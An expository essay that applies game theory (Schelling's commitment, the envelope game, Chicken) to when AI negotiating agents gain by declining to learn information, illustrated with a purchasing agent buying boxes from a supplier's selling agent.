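# Information avoidance and commitment in negotiation between AI agents

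## What an agent can decline to learn, and why it might

Information avoidance is the choice not to learn something relevant that one could learn with little or no effort or expense. Economists have argued since the 1950s that a bargainer can gain from ignorance, provided the other side is aware of it, even though negotiators usually want to know more about the other side. The point has become practical now that AI agents negotiate terms with suppliers and close deals at scale, as the payments trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

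Suppose a purchasing agent buys cardboard boxes every Monday for a food company from a selling agent that represents the box maker. With one database query, the purchasing agent could pull the box maker's credit file and find out how badly it needs the sale, but the credit bureau notifies a company whenever somebody pulls its file. If the purchasing agent finds that the supplier is short of cash, it can push the price down that Monday. But the selling agent will learn of the query and can guess its purpose. It may then raise its opening quotes, or stop reserving capacity for a customer that pushes for lower prices when the supplier is short of cash. Over a year, the purchasing agent might pay less if it didn't pull the file and the supplier could see that it hadn't.

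The *agent* is the party deciding whether to learn something, and the *counterpart* is the party it negotiates with. A *type* is a lasting private fact about a party that affects the bargain, such as its objectives, its patience or its reservation price (the worst price it would still accept). The box maker's type would include a chronic cash shortage, but not one customer's late payment this week. Because the two agents meet every Monday, they are in a *repeated game*, in which the same parties play the same kind of round again and again and each can base its behaviour today on what happened before. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by deviating alone. It need not be a good outcome, and two agents that distrust each other every Monday may well be in one. A *commitment* is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can see and believe, which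 excludes private resolutions and promises that nobody believes.

### Temptations, types and commitments

Besides the credit file, the purchasing agent could also check that morning's price at a rival box maker before confirming its standing order. The price would show the agent its temptation, which is what it would gain in the present round by defecting, in this case by dropping the order and buying elsewhere. Temptation changes from week to week, so an agent that prefers not to know it has to decline to look every Monday, and the counterpart can observe each refusal. Game theorists isolate this case in the envelope game, where one player may open an envelope showing its temptation before it acts, and the other player sees whether it did.

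The credit file reveals the counterpart's type. A type lasts, so an agent that has looked once still knows it even if it declines to look next Monday. In practice, the file also reveals much of the agent's temptation, because the agent can press a desperate supplier for better terms.

An agent can also decline to learn its counterpart's strategy, such as how a selling agent will answer each offer, and any commitments it has made, such as its owner forbidding it to go below a certain price. People learn a human negotiator's strategy by asking and probing, but with software it may be possible to read the code or run a copy and watch. A supplier hides its reservation price but normally wants its commitments known, because a commitment only works on somebody who has heard of it. An agent that avoids learning the reservation price therefore usually helps the supplier, while one that avoids hearing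 about a commitment keeps it from working.

### Whose choice, and for what reason

Not every gap in an agent's knowledge counts as avoidance. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the economics and psychology, sets two conditions. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would refuse it even if access were free. If the credit bureau closes its files to buyers, the purchasing agent's ignorance is imposed and doesn't count as avoidance.

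The difference between declining information and having no access to it matters because a refusal is evidence about whoever refuses. A supplier that sees a buyer leave an accessible file unread learns something about how the buyer means to behave, which it would not learn if the buyer had no access. For other purposes, the cause of the ignorance is irrelevant. A party that cannot receive a threat is protected from it whether it unplugged its own telephone or a storm brought down the line, as long as the other side knows the line is dead.

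Golman and colleagues also include inattention and motivated forgetting among the methods of information avoidance. Software may be better at motivated forgetting than people, who are rather bad at it, because an agent whose memory is a database can delete a record. The agent would still have to convince its counterpart that no copy survives. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raised the possibility that AI agents will seek a strategic advantage by choosing not to encode new data in memory, and they noted that doing so has no value for an agent acting alone.

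People often avoid information for comfort. Investors look at their portfolios less when the market is down. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that Golman and colleagues describe, 5 percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they carried one herpes virus, and 16 percent did so for the virus that most of them thought more serious. The participants had no counterpart to bargain with, so not knowing could not get them better terms. It can in a negotiation, as in an example the same review takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A union leader chooses not to poll the members on whether they would accept management's first offer. Management might like to know the lowest wage the members would take, but the leader does not know it, and this credible uncertainty helps the leader bargain on the members' behalf.

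Only this second, strategic kind of avoidance has an obvious application to software that makes purchases, but the two kinds can look identical from outside. A person who leaves an envelope sealed may be trying to reassure a partner or to avoid a guilty conscience, and it takes a careful experiment to tell which.

### Why a lone decision-maker should always look

The case against avoidance starts from a theorem. It goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, whose paper Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, began the formal ranking of sources of information by how useful they are. Write θ for the unknown state of the world, s for a signal about it, a for the action and u for the payoff. Then, for a decision-maker facing nature alone,

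E[ max over a of E[u(a, θ) | s] ] ≥ max over a of E[u(a, θ)].

On the left, the decision-maker sees the signal before picking the best action; on the right, it picks one action without seeing it. The left side can never be smaller, because a decision-maker who has seen the signal can still choose the action it would have chosen otherwise. Blackwell's result also covers noisy signals. As *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains, adding further noise to an observation cannot raise the expected payoff of someone who reasons correctly about probabilities.

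Suppose the purchasing agent is deciding whether to order an extra pallet of boxes. The pallet earns 10 if demand is high and loses 6 if demand is low, and the two are equally likely. Ordering without a forecast is worth 2 on average. With a perfect forecast, the agent orders only when demand will be high, which is worth 5 on average, so the forecast is worth 3. No choice of numbers makes the forecast worth less than zero. This argument assumes an ideal decision-maker who can get and process information without expense or effort and is not hurt by bad news. Without those assumptions, someone deciding alone may avoid information, like the investor with the unopened statement. Negotiators can have reason to avoid it even when the assumptions hold.

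### Where the theorem stops

The claim that an informed party can always act as though it were uninformed fails once there is a second player. Bertschinger and colleagues use the standard example of two firms that make the same good at the same cost. To use invented numbers, suppose the market price is 12 minus the firms' total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm instead moves first and the other sees its choice, the leader makes 6 units and the follower's best reply is 3. The price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

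The only change for the follower is that it knows more, and this lowers its earnings by 7. It would do better if it could convince the leader that it will ignore what it sees and make 4 units regardless, because the leader would then go back to making 4. But the leader has no reason to believe this, because once 6 units are on the market, the follower earns 9 by adjusting and only 8 by making 4.

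The follower lost money because the leader knew the follower would see its choice, not because knowledge itself is harmful. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the usual demonstration that information can hurt a player compares the equilibria of two different games. Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and showed that when only one player's information improves, that player is never worse off at equilibrium. In the duopoly, if the follower had secretly seen the leader's choice, the leader would still have produced 4 units and the follower would still have earned 16.

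A purchasing agent that secretly pulls the credit file is not harmed by it that Monday. Any harm comes later, if the selling agent notices that the discounts it has to give always come in its worst months.

There also has to be more at stake than how to divide a fixed sum. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, found that extra information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In other games it can hurt some or all of the players. Haggling over the price of boxes is not zero-sum, because if the talks collapse, the food company has no boxes and the box maker has no sale.

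### Schelling's unreachable party

Commitments have force because a negotiation can collapse. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) held that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, and show the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

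A representative can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling pointed out that an agent can be firmer than its principal if its instructions are visibly hard to change. Purchasing software fits that description worryingly well. Hadfield and Koh add that people can shape an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human representative's, and that a principal often does better by sending a representative who is less eager to agree. If both principals do this, both agents may prefer to walk away, and Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

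An agent may gain by not receiving messages, because a commitment has to be communicated to influence the other side. Schelling imagines a culture in which certain words make an offer final. When the parties meet face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they negotiate by letter, each may have signed before the other's letter arrives, which leaves both bound to incompatible demands. The advantage in negotiating by letter may go to the party known to be unavailable for messages, because nothing the other side sends can deter it from making its own commitment.

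A threat can also fail because it can't be delivered. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. According to a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection from Schelling's later book, a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency can similarly press its debtors without being available to hear their pleas or threats. Being out of reach helps only before the other side has committed itself. After that, missing the message doesn't protect the target from the threat.

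The game of Chicken illustrates this. Two drivers head for each other, and each can yield or hold course. If both yield, they get 2 each. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither yields, both get 0. Each driver does best to yield if the other will hold course (1 rather than 0) and to hold course if the other will yield (3 rather than 2). So a rival who can commit to holding course, and make sure the agent knows it, gets 3 and leaves the agent with 1.

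If the line of communication is cut and the rival knows it, the rival gains nothing by committing first, because the agent will act the same way whether or not the rival commits. If the rival expects the agent to hold course, its best move is to yield, and the agent gets a payoff of 3.

That last step requires more than ignorance. An unreachable agent will still end up with 1 if everybody expects it to yield. Being unreachable prevents the rival from swaying the agent with an announcement, but the rival must also have some separate reason to think the agent will hold course.

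Some rivals will commit anyway, perhaps because they misjudged the situation or because their owners hard-coded the policy. An agent that has heard of the commitment yields and gets 1. If it has not heard and holds course, both sides get 0. Suppose a fraction q of rivals always commit and the rest commit only when it pays. A reachable agent gets 1 from all of them. An unreachable agent known to hold course gets 3 from the flexible rivals and 0 from the others, for an average of 3(1 − q), which is better than 1 as long as q is below two thirds. The threshold is this high because a collision does little damage. If a collision gave each side −10 instead of 0, being unreachable would be better only when q is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. If both sides follow this reasoning, each has a motive to bind itself before it can hear from the other, which is how commitment races start.

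### What to ask of any case

So whether an agent gains by not knowing depends on the people and programs around it, and partly on whether they can tell that it avoided the information. A driver gets no benefit from turning off the radio if the rival believes it is on. In the box trade, the credit bureau's notices make the purchasing agent's claim that it has not looked credible. Without them, the other side would have little more reason to believe that claim than any other unsupported one.

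The value of declining to look also depends on what the agent would do with the information. The supplier has reason to reward a buyer for leaving the file shut only if the buyer would have used the contents against it, and it is uncertain whether current agents would do so effectively. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) studied negotiating agents built on large language models and found that they formed usable pictures of what their partners wanted and adjusted their offers accordingly, but mostly failed to get much for themselves in return. Where one side knew more about its partner, that side tended to make the more poorly compensated concessions. A buyer like that gives up very little by not looking, so its restraint would mean less to the supplier than a more capable buyer's would.

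In Chicken, the only rival that can take advantage of an agent's ignorance is one that was always going to hold course. In the weekly box trade, a financially healthy supplier can plead hardship every Monday to a buyer that deliberately never checks its suppliers' finances, and a supplier close to bankruptcy can ask the same buyer for payment in advance.

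## Cooperating without looking in repeated games

A purchasing agent that confirms its standing order without checking the rival box maker's price will sometimes miss a bargain. This can still be worthwhile if the supplier rewards a buyer that doesn't check with better terms, worth more than the missed bargains. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, used the envelope game to work out when not checking is the better policy. They had people in mind rather than software. Most of us admire a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and are wary of one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both do the job.

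### How the game works

Each round has four steps. First, the agent's temptation is drawn at random, high with probability h and low otherwise, and recorded on a note sealed in an envelope. Second, the agent opens the envelope or leaves it shut. Third, the agent cooperates or defects, without knowing the temptation if it left the envelope shut. Fourth, the counterpart sees both of the agent's decisions and either ends the relationship or agrees to continue. If the counterpart agrees, another round follows with probability w, with a new envelope.

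When the agent cooperates, it earns a and the counterpart earns b. When it defects, it earns cL if the temptation is low and cH if it is high, and the counterpart gets d, which is negative. Defecting always pays more in the present round (cH > cL > a > 0), so only the prospect of later rounds can keep the agent cooperating. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that high temptation is rarer than low, and that

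(1 − h)b + h·d < 0.

The left side is the counterpart's average earnings per round from an agent that cooperates at low temptation and defects at high temptation. Because it is negative, the counterpart would rather have no partner than that one. (Hoffman and colleagues write p for the chance of low temptation, which is 1 − h here.)

In the box trade, the envelope holds the rival's price that morning. The supplier has already cut the cardboard by the time the buyer defects, so the supplier bears the loss d.

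### Two conditions for stable cooperation

Suppose the counterpart leaves as soon as the agent looks or defects. An agent that cooperates without looking earns *a* in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*), so the relationship is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to the agent.

The agent could deviate by defecting blind. That earns it the average temptation, (1 − h)cL + h·cH, once, and then the counterpart leaves. It could also deviate by looking. But the counterpart will leave after a look whatever the agent does next, so an agent that has looked may as well defect at either temptation, and this also earns the average. Neither deviation pays as long as

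a/(1 − w) ≥ (1 − h)cL + h·cH.

Now suppose the counterpart tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection. The agent can open every envelope for free. When it finds a high temptation, it can take cH now and lose the relationship, or cooperate and keep a relationship worth a/(1 − w). It will cooperate in every round only if

a/(1 − w) ≥ cH.

The second condition is harder to meet because cH is larger than the average. An agent that looks must be willing to turn down the largest temptation when it knows it has one, whereas an agent that never looks only has to turn down the average. Cooperation therefore depends on not looking when

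(1 − h)cL + h·cH ≤ a/(1 − w) < cH.

Another equilibrium always exists, in which the agent defects at once and the counterpart always leaves. Hoffman and colleagues show that there are no others among strategies that neither randomise nor depend on the round number. The conditions therefore show where blind cooperation can last, but they don't guarantee that two parties will reach it.

For example, let a = 1, b = 1, d = −5, cL = 2, cH = 10, h = 0.2 and w = 0.8. The relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to the agent. The average temptation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and the highest is 10. Since 5 is more than 3.6 but less than 10, the agent can sustain cooperation only by not looking. With these numbers, Hoffman and colleagues' formulas for each pair of strategies give the following totals, with the agent's payoff first.

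| Agent's strategy | Counterpart leaves after a look or a defection | Counterpart leaves only after a defection | Counterpart always leaves after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, but always cooperate | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Look, and cooperate only at low temptation | 2.8, −0.2 | 7.8, −0.56 | 2.8, −0.2 |
| Always defect | 3.6, −5 | 3.6, −5 | 3.6, −5 |

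The agent would do best, with a total payoff of 7.8, by opening every envelope, cooperating while the temptation is low and defecting the first time it is high. It would earn an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per round, over an average of 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8 rounds. But the counterpart would lose about 0.56, so it has no reason to accept. In practice, the agent chooses between 5 for cooperating without looking and 3.6 for defecting.

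### Why the counterpart would really leave

The counterpart is better off leaving an agent that reads a note, because an agent that looks and stays in the relationship will defect at the first high temptation. The counterpart expects to lose from further dealings with such an agent and gets 0 by leaving. This holds even if the agent cooperated straight after looking, and even though the look itself does the counterpart no harm.

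In equilibrium, the counterpart expects an even worse outcome. Both sides expect the relationship to end after a look, so the agent has no reason to cooperate even at low temptation, because defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. A counterpart that stayed for another round would lose 5. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, acknowledged a criticism of this part of the model: a real person who looks would probably still cooperate when the temptation was low. In the example, the counterpart does better to leave whether or not the agent would cooperate at low temptation, so the criticism doesn't undermine the threat to leave.

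A bigger problem is that some of the agents that look may be harmless. A purchasing agent might check the rival's price every Monday because the accounts department wants a record of it, and keep its standing order regardless. Staying with this agent is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the counterpart, while staying with an opportunist loses it 0.8 × 0.56, or about 0.44. After a look followed by cooperation, the counterpart should therefore leave only if it is at least 90 percent sure that it is dealing with an opportunist. This problem doesn't arise in Hoffman and colleagues' model because the counterpart knows the agent's payoffs, and an agent with those payoffs would not turn down a 10. A supplier that deals with software from many companies knows much less. Still, if it lost 20 instead of 5 from a defection, it should leave once it was about 36 percent sure.

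Hoffman and colleagues argue that even a small chance of a look makes it worthwhile for the counterpart to watch for one, which answers the objection that watching would be pointless if no agent ever looked. They also prove that the equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that it does not rely on empty threats.

### When looking does no harm

With the example's other numbers fixed, only blind cooperation works when w is between about 0.72 and 0.9, which gives an expected relationship length of 3.6 to 10 rounds. In shorter relationships, even a blind agent does better by defecting. In longer ones, the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation, so the agent can look and still cooperate.

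This limits how much the envelope game can explain about the box trade. If both sides expect weekly orders to continue for about a year, w is roughly 0.98 and the relationship is worth 50, five times the largest temptation in the example. The supplier then has no reason to care whether the buyer checks other prices. Hoffman and colleagues likewise say that if a business partner could cut you out of a deal that is small compared with the partnership, it doesn't matter that the partner is calculating. In a long relationship, not looking matters only if an occasional temptation is large enough to be worth ending the relationship for.

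The counterpart can also tolerate looking if defections do it little harm. Suppose the supplier can resell most of a cancelled order, so that d is −2 instead of −5. An agent that defects only at high temptation is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per round to the supplier. The supplier would prefer a blind cooperator, but it earns more from this agent than from no customer.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Playing the ‘envelope game’* (2015), Yoeli applied the same reasoning to companies that hold personal data. Customers should care whether a company is principled when its temptation to misuse their data varies a lot over time, and when they would lose a lot from a defection because they have already handed the data over or can't easily leave.

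An agent that never looks still has to know how often high temptations occur. If that probability, h, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the average temptation becomes 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. This is more than the relationship is worth, so the agent does better to defect without looking. Hoffman and colleagues use this to explain why people might fall out of love after a lasting change in their prospects but not after one tempting encounter.

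The game gives both sides the values of h, cL and cH, but a purchasing agent that never checks rival prices would have trouble noticing that the market had changed. It might rely on a price index published a month late, which would show the general level of prices but not that morning's offer.

### A version with a single encounter

The agent can also gain from not looking when the two parties meet only once. Hilbe and colleagues changed the order of the moves. Chance sets the temptation, and the agent chooses whether to look at it. The counterpart sees whether the agent looked, then either exits, which leaves both sides with 0, or continues. If the counterpart continues, the agent cooperates or defects, and the game ends.

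Because there are no later rounds, the agent needs some other reason to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues therefore assume that cooperating gives the agent a higher payoff than defecting when temptation is low, and a lower one when temptation is high (cL < a < cH). They also let the harm to the counterpart depend on the temptation, with dL and dH as the counterpart's payoffs when the agent defects at low and high temptation.

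The solution works backwards from the last move. An agent that has looked cooperates when the temptation is low and defects when it is high. An agent that hasn't looked cooperates if a is at least the average temptation, or equivalently if h ≤ (a − cL)/(cH − cL).

Now take the counterpart's decision. It continues with an agent that hasn't looked if it expects that agent to cooperate. From an agent that has looked, it expects (1 − h)b + h·dH, which is negative if h > b/(b − dH), and in that case it exits. The agent, which moves first, would like to look whenever the counterpart will put up with it. So it cooperates without looking when

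b/(b − dH) < h ≤ (a − cL)/(cH − cL).

If h is at or below the lower bound, high temptations are so rare that the counterpart will deal with an agent that looks and occasionally defects. If h is above both bounds, even an agent that doesn't look would defect, so the counterpart exits. The same bounds hold with more than two levels of temptation if one averages the levels below a and, separately, those above a.

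Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations with a = b = 4, cL = 1, cH = 5, dL = −2 and dH = −10. With these values, the lower bound is 4/14, or about 0.29, and the upper bound is 0.75. If dL and dH are swapped, so that defection hurts the counterpart most when the agent gains least from it, the lower bound rises to about 0.67 and the range nearly disappears.

Not looking at the gains from defecting is most useful when those gains tend to be largest at the times when defection would hurt the counterpart most. This could easily be the case for an agent buying boxes. A rival supplier is likely to cut its price when there are too many boxes on the market, which is also when the current supplier will struggle to find another buyer for a cancelled order.

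The single-encounter version has one equilibrium outcome for any given set of payoffs, whereas the repeated game has several equilibria and no rule for choosing among them. The single-encounter version also doesn't require an agent to defect forever once it has looked. But it applies only to agents that would sometimes cooperate for their own immediate benefit.

### Why the look has to be visible

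Suppose that, in the repeated example, the agent finds a way to open the envelope in secret. It can now earn 7.8 instead of 5, as long as the counterpart suspects nothing. Once the counterpart knows that secret looks are possible, an apparently sealed envelope no longer reassures it. It expects to lose 0.56 from continuing, so it leaves. This hurts even an agent that didn't intend to look, because that agent can't show that it is different.

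The counterpart doesn't have to catch every look. Suppose it notices each one with probability q and never raises a false alarm. An agent that looks once and then goes back to cooperating blind can expect

0.8 × [1 + 0.8 × 5 × (1 − q)] + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 + 3.2(1 − q).

This is less than 5 if q is above about 0.31. So in the example, a supplier that detects one look in three can deter looking, provided the buyer knows it does.

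Hoffman and colleagues argue that people often have trouble hiding that they looked, because those who deliberate take longer to answer, their pupils widen and they ask questions. Software shows none of these signs. A price query takes a fraction of a second and may leave no trace outside the company that made it, so an agent would need a technical way to prove that it hadn't looked.

Hilbe and colleagues call not looking a kind of commitment, but the agent commits only to choosing without regard to the present temptation. It can still defect without looking, but doesn't because that would lower its average payoff. They contrast this with the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions commit people to actions that would never benefit them. Frank has to assume that nobody can learn to display the emotion and then do as they please, and the envelope game likewise assumes that nobody can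 learn to look while appearing not to.

### Honest disclosure and compensation

In the single-encounter game, an agent that could look and then prove what it had found would earn less on average than one that cooperates without looking. If its temptation were low, it would show the note, the counterpart would continue, and both would gain. If its temptation were high, it would have nothing helpful to show, and the counterpart would exit. The agent's average payoff would be (1 − h)a, compared with a for cooperating without looking.

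Disclosure is worse than ignorance whenever blind cooperation is possible, but it helps when h is too high for blind cooperation. With the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues used and h = 0.9, a blind agent would defect, so the counterpart would refuse to deal with it. Disclosure would allow cooperation in the one deal in ten where the temptation is low. The agent would need to show the note itself, because it has a reason to lie about what the note says. When the temptation is high, it earns 5 if the counterpart believes a false report and 0 if the counterpart exits.

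Compensating the counterpart could work even better in the repeated example. When the agent defects at high temptation, it gains 10 and the counterpart gets −5 instead of 1. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the supplier about the rival's offer, drops the order and pays the supplier 6. The supplier then ends up with 1, the same as if the agent had cooperated, and the agent keeps 4 instead of 1.

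This agent would earn 8 instead of 5 over the whole relationship. It would also have reason to pay the 6, because doing so preserves a future worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The supplier wouldn't need proof of the rival's price, since no buyer would pay 6 to take advantage of a temptation worth only 2.

The envelope game has no payments like a cancellation fee, so it can't show that ignorance is better than one. Ordinary purchasing contracts can easily include a fee, which may well be the simpler solution. Not looking seems more useful when the parties can't put a price on the defection, or when the counterpart would never learn of it.

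### Simulated populations

A proof that nobody gains by abandoning blind cooperation doesn't show how blind cooperation would begin. Hoffman and colleagues therefore simulated a population of agents and a population of counterparts using the replicator dynamic, a standard model of evolution and imitation in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff. The agents had the four strategies listed for them in the table above, and the counterparts had their three.

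For each of 50 values of a, Hoffman and colleagues started the populations from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and recorded which strategies remained after 1,000 generations. The populations always settled into one of three outcomes, which matched the three equilibria and were stable under the same conditions. In one outcome, all agents defected and nearly all counterparts left regardless of what happened. In another, all agents cooperated without looking. In the third, all agents cooperated, some after looking and others without looking, and counterparts left only after a defection.

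When all agents cooperate without looking, some counterparts would leave after a look and others would leave only after a defection. Both kinds earn the same, because nobody looks. But the strict counterparts have to make up a minimum share of the population. Call the share x. An agent that starts looking, and defects at the first high temptation, earns 2.8 against a strict counterpart and 7.8 against a tolerant one. In the worked example, looking doesn't pay as long as

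2.8x + 7.8(1 − x) ≤ 5,

so x must be at least about 56 percent. The tolerant counterparts benefit from the strict ones' vigilance without having to be vigilant themselves, and if there are too many of them, agents will start to look again.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated the single-encounter game with 100 agents and 100 counterparts. At the start, every agent defected without looking and every counterpart exited. At each step, one individual compared its payoff with that of another member of its population and was more likely to copy that member's strategy if that member was doing better. Occasionally, an individual switched strategy at random.

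When agents faced a high temptation in 90 percent of encounters (h = 0.9), counterparts kept exiting. With h = 0.6, agents soon learned to cooperate without looking, and counterparts learned to deal with them. With h = 0.2, counterparts let agents look, and agents cooperated about 80 percent of the time. Agents cooperated more with h = 0.6 than with h = 0.2 because counterparts did not allow them to look at the higher value. Hilbe and colleagues then tested 2,500 combinations of h and the relationship between the two sides' payoffs, and the results agreed with the bounds they had derived.

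These simulations add to the proofs by dropping the assumption that players reason correctly and expect others to do the same. The simulated players only copy whoever is doing well, which is arguably how companies choose purchasing software. But the result depends on players copying success fairly reliably. When payoffs had little influence on whom they copied, all strategies stayed about equally common and only a quarter of encounters ended in cooperation.

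But a simulation can only compare the strategies it includes, and neither set of runs included looking in secret, the strategy most likely to wreck the arrangement. The runs also can't show how common blind cooperation is in real life, because the share that end in it depends on how the researchers chose the starting mixtures.

Schmid and Hilbe (2021) later extended this work in *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction*, which proposed two simple models in which ignorance evolves among individuals who care only about their own payoffs. Another project involving Hilbe, described by the science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, grew out of preliminary simulations in which players' ignorance about the state of the game seemed to help cooperation. The project then studied in which games precise information is useful.

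### Not looking as a signal

In the game that Hoffman and colleagues designed, the counterpart already knows the agent's payoffs, so it learns nothing about the agent's character by seeing it look. The counterpart's threat to leave works by forcing the agent to choose without looking. Perez Escudero, Friedman and Gore (2016), in *Preferential interactions promote blind cooperation and informed defection*, pointed out that the counterpart can have a second reason to care about looking. If agents differ and the counterpart doesn't know which kind it has met, it can learn something about the agent's kind by seeing it look.

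Suppose the rival box maker usually undercuts the supplier by 5 percent and occasionally by 30 percent. A loyal buyer would stay with the supplier in both cases, a disloyal buyer would switch in both, and a wavering buyer would stay at 5 percent but switch at 30. Only the wavering buyer needs to know the rival's price. If a buyer checks the price and then confirms its order, the supplier can infer that it is wavering and will switch when the rival offers 30 percent. A buyer that confirms without checking is probably loyal. A supplier with limited capacity would sensibly reserve it for the loyal buyer, even with no intention of punishing the others.

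The preference reverses when the buyer cancels. A buyer that checks the price before canceling is wavering and may return next week, but one that cancels without checking probably won't return. Perez Escudero and colleagues found that counterparts should therefore prefer informed defectors to blind ones. The threat to leave after any look does not explain this preference, so experimenters could test for the preference to tell the two mechanisms apart.

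The two can also work together. If suppliers reserve capacity for buyers that don't check, the wavering buyer has a reason to stop checking. The sealed envelope is then weaker evidence of loyalty, but the supplier gets cooperation from both buyers without either of them checking.

To test their results, the researchers simulated between 100,000 and a million combinations of strategies over several thousand rounds, according to MIT News' *Using evolutionary dynamics and game theory to understand personal relations*. When all agents were alike, looking mattered only because counterparts could punish it. When there were two kinds of agent, counterparts used looking to tell the two kinds apart. Since the game allows infinitely many strategies, the researchers also checked their equilibria by proof, testing whether a player could gain by changing any single decision in a strategy. The simulations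 showed whether the equilibria were stable.

In a conference abstract, *Population heterogeneity promotes a preference for blind cooperation*, the same researchers reported that aversion to looking becomes much more common as a population becomes more diverse, because there is more to gain by distinguishing good partners from bad ones. Diversity may matter for software agents too. If a hundred companies run the same purchasing agent with similar instructions, a supplier that has dealt with a few of them will learn little from seeing another one check a price, though the supplier could still threaten to leave. If each company writes its own instructions, the supplier learns more from seeing an agent check.

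A player can also pretend that its decision depends on what it sees. Perez Escudero told MIT News that people who have already decided to refuse a favour will often ask what it is first, so that they don't seem like someone who would refuse even the smallest one. A purchasing agent that had already decided to cancel could likewise request a quote from the rival first. This would take almost no effort, so suppliers would have little reason to think that a buyer that checks before cancelling is more likely to return than one that cancels without checking.

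## When the hidden fact is the counterpart's own type

Unlike a rival's weekly price, the box maker's chronic cash shortage lasts, and the box maker already knows about it. So if the box maker hears that the purchasing agent has pulled its credit file, it can work out what the agent now knows. Hoffman and colleagues assume a new temptation in every round. If the temptation instead stays the same from round to round, with the numbers from the worked example unchanged, cooperation without looking becomes much harder to sustain.

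### Why a strong supplier forgives a look

Suppose that 20 percent of suppliers are weak and the rest are strong. A weak supplier needs cash so badly that the agent could gain 10 by defecting in any round. For example, the agent could refuse to pay for a finished order without a steep discount. It could gain only 2 by defecting against a strong supplier. Each supplier knows its own type, and the agent can learn it by looking once. As before, cooperation earns each side 1 per round, a defection leaves the supplier with −5, and lasting cooperation is worth 5 to each side.

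A strong supplier stays after learning that the agent looked, because it knows the agent can never gain more than 2 by defecting. The agent will keep a relationship worth 5 rather than take 2 now. In the original envelope game, by contrast, the counterpart leaves because a later envelope may hold a 10. If the strong supplier left, it would give up 0.8 × 5 = 4 in expected future earnings without avoiding any loss.

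The agent can therefore look, cooperate with strong suppliers and defect against weak ones. A weak supplier will leave after the defection, but by then the agent has its 10. On average, the agent earns

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6,

compared with 5 for not looking.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As long as cL is below a/(1 − w), looking is better when

(1 − h) × a/(1 − w) + h·cH > a/(1 − w),

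which simplifies to cH > a/(1 − w). In the original game, that was also the condition under which an agent that looked could not be trusted. If cH is lower, the agent would cooperate with everyone whatever it found, so nobody needs it to stay ignorant. If cH is higher, weak suppliers do need it to stay ignorant, and the agent gains by looking.

When the agent opens the file, suppliers lose more on average than the agent gains. A weak supplier ends up with −5 instead of 5, so the average across both types falls from 5 to 3, while the agent gains only 1. A new company that doesn't yet know whether it will run short of cash could therefore pay the agent between 1 and 2 for a binding promise not to open the file, and both would expect to benefit. Once suppliers know their types, a strong one has no reason to pay, and a weak one that offers to pay reveals that it is weak. The weak supplier could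 still keep the agent's cooperation by handing over an extra 1 in every round, which would raise the value of the relationship to the agent from 5 to 10, but the supplier would then earn nothing.

### What would make strong suppliers leave

Agents still avoid looking if strong suppliers also leave after a look. No supplier will then keep dealing with an agent that has looked, so the agent defects at once and earns the average temptation payoff of 3.6, which is less than 5.

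This is an equilibrium: the strong supplier leaves because it expects the agent to defect in the next round, and the agent would defect because it expects the supplier to leave. But it is fragile, because both sides know they could continue and earn 5 each, and one conversation might persuade them to do so.

If the agent can't tell in advance which strong suppliers will leave, only about 31 percent of them need to leave before looking stops being worthwhile. The calculation is the same as for a supplier that notices only some looks. But each strong supplier that leaves gives up 4 to protect weak competitors, and it is hard to see why one would do so unless it cares about its reputation or might become weak itself one day.

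### How far a counterpart can exploit blind cooperation

Suppose again that temptations change every week, but now the supplier can influence them. Each Monday it makes a request, such as a later delivery date or payment in advance, and the agent grants it without checking what it would gain by refusing. The gain would be 2 for most requests and 10 for the costly ones. The supplier decides how often to make a costly request, and so chooses h. In the model, the supplier earns the same from every act of cooperation, but in practice costly favours are often worth the most to whoever receives them.

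The agent does better to cooperate blind as long as the average temptation is no more than 5:

(1 − h) × 2 + h × 10 ≤ 5, so h ≤ 0.375.

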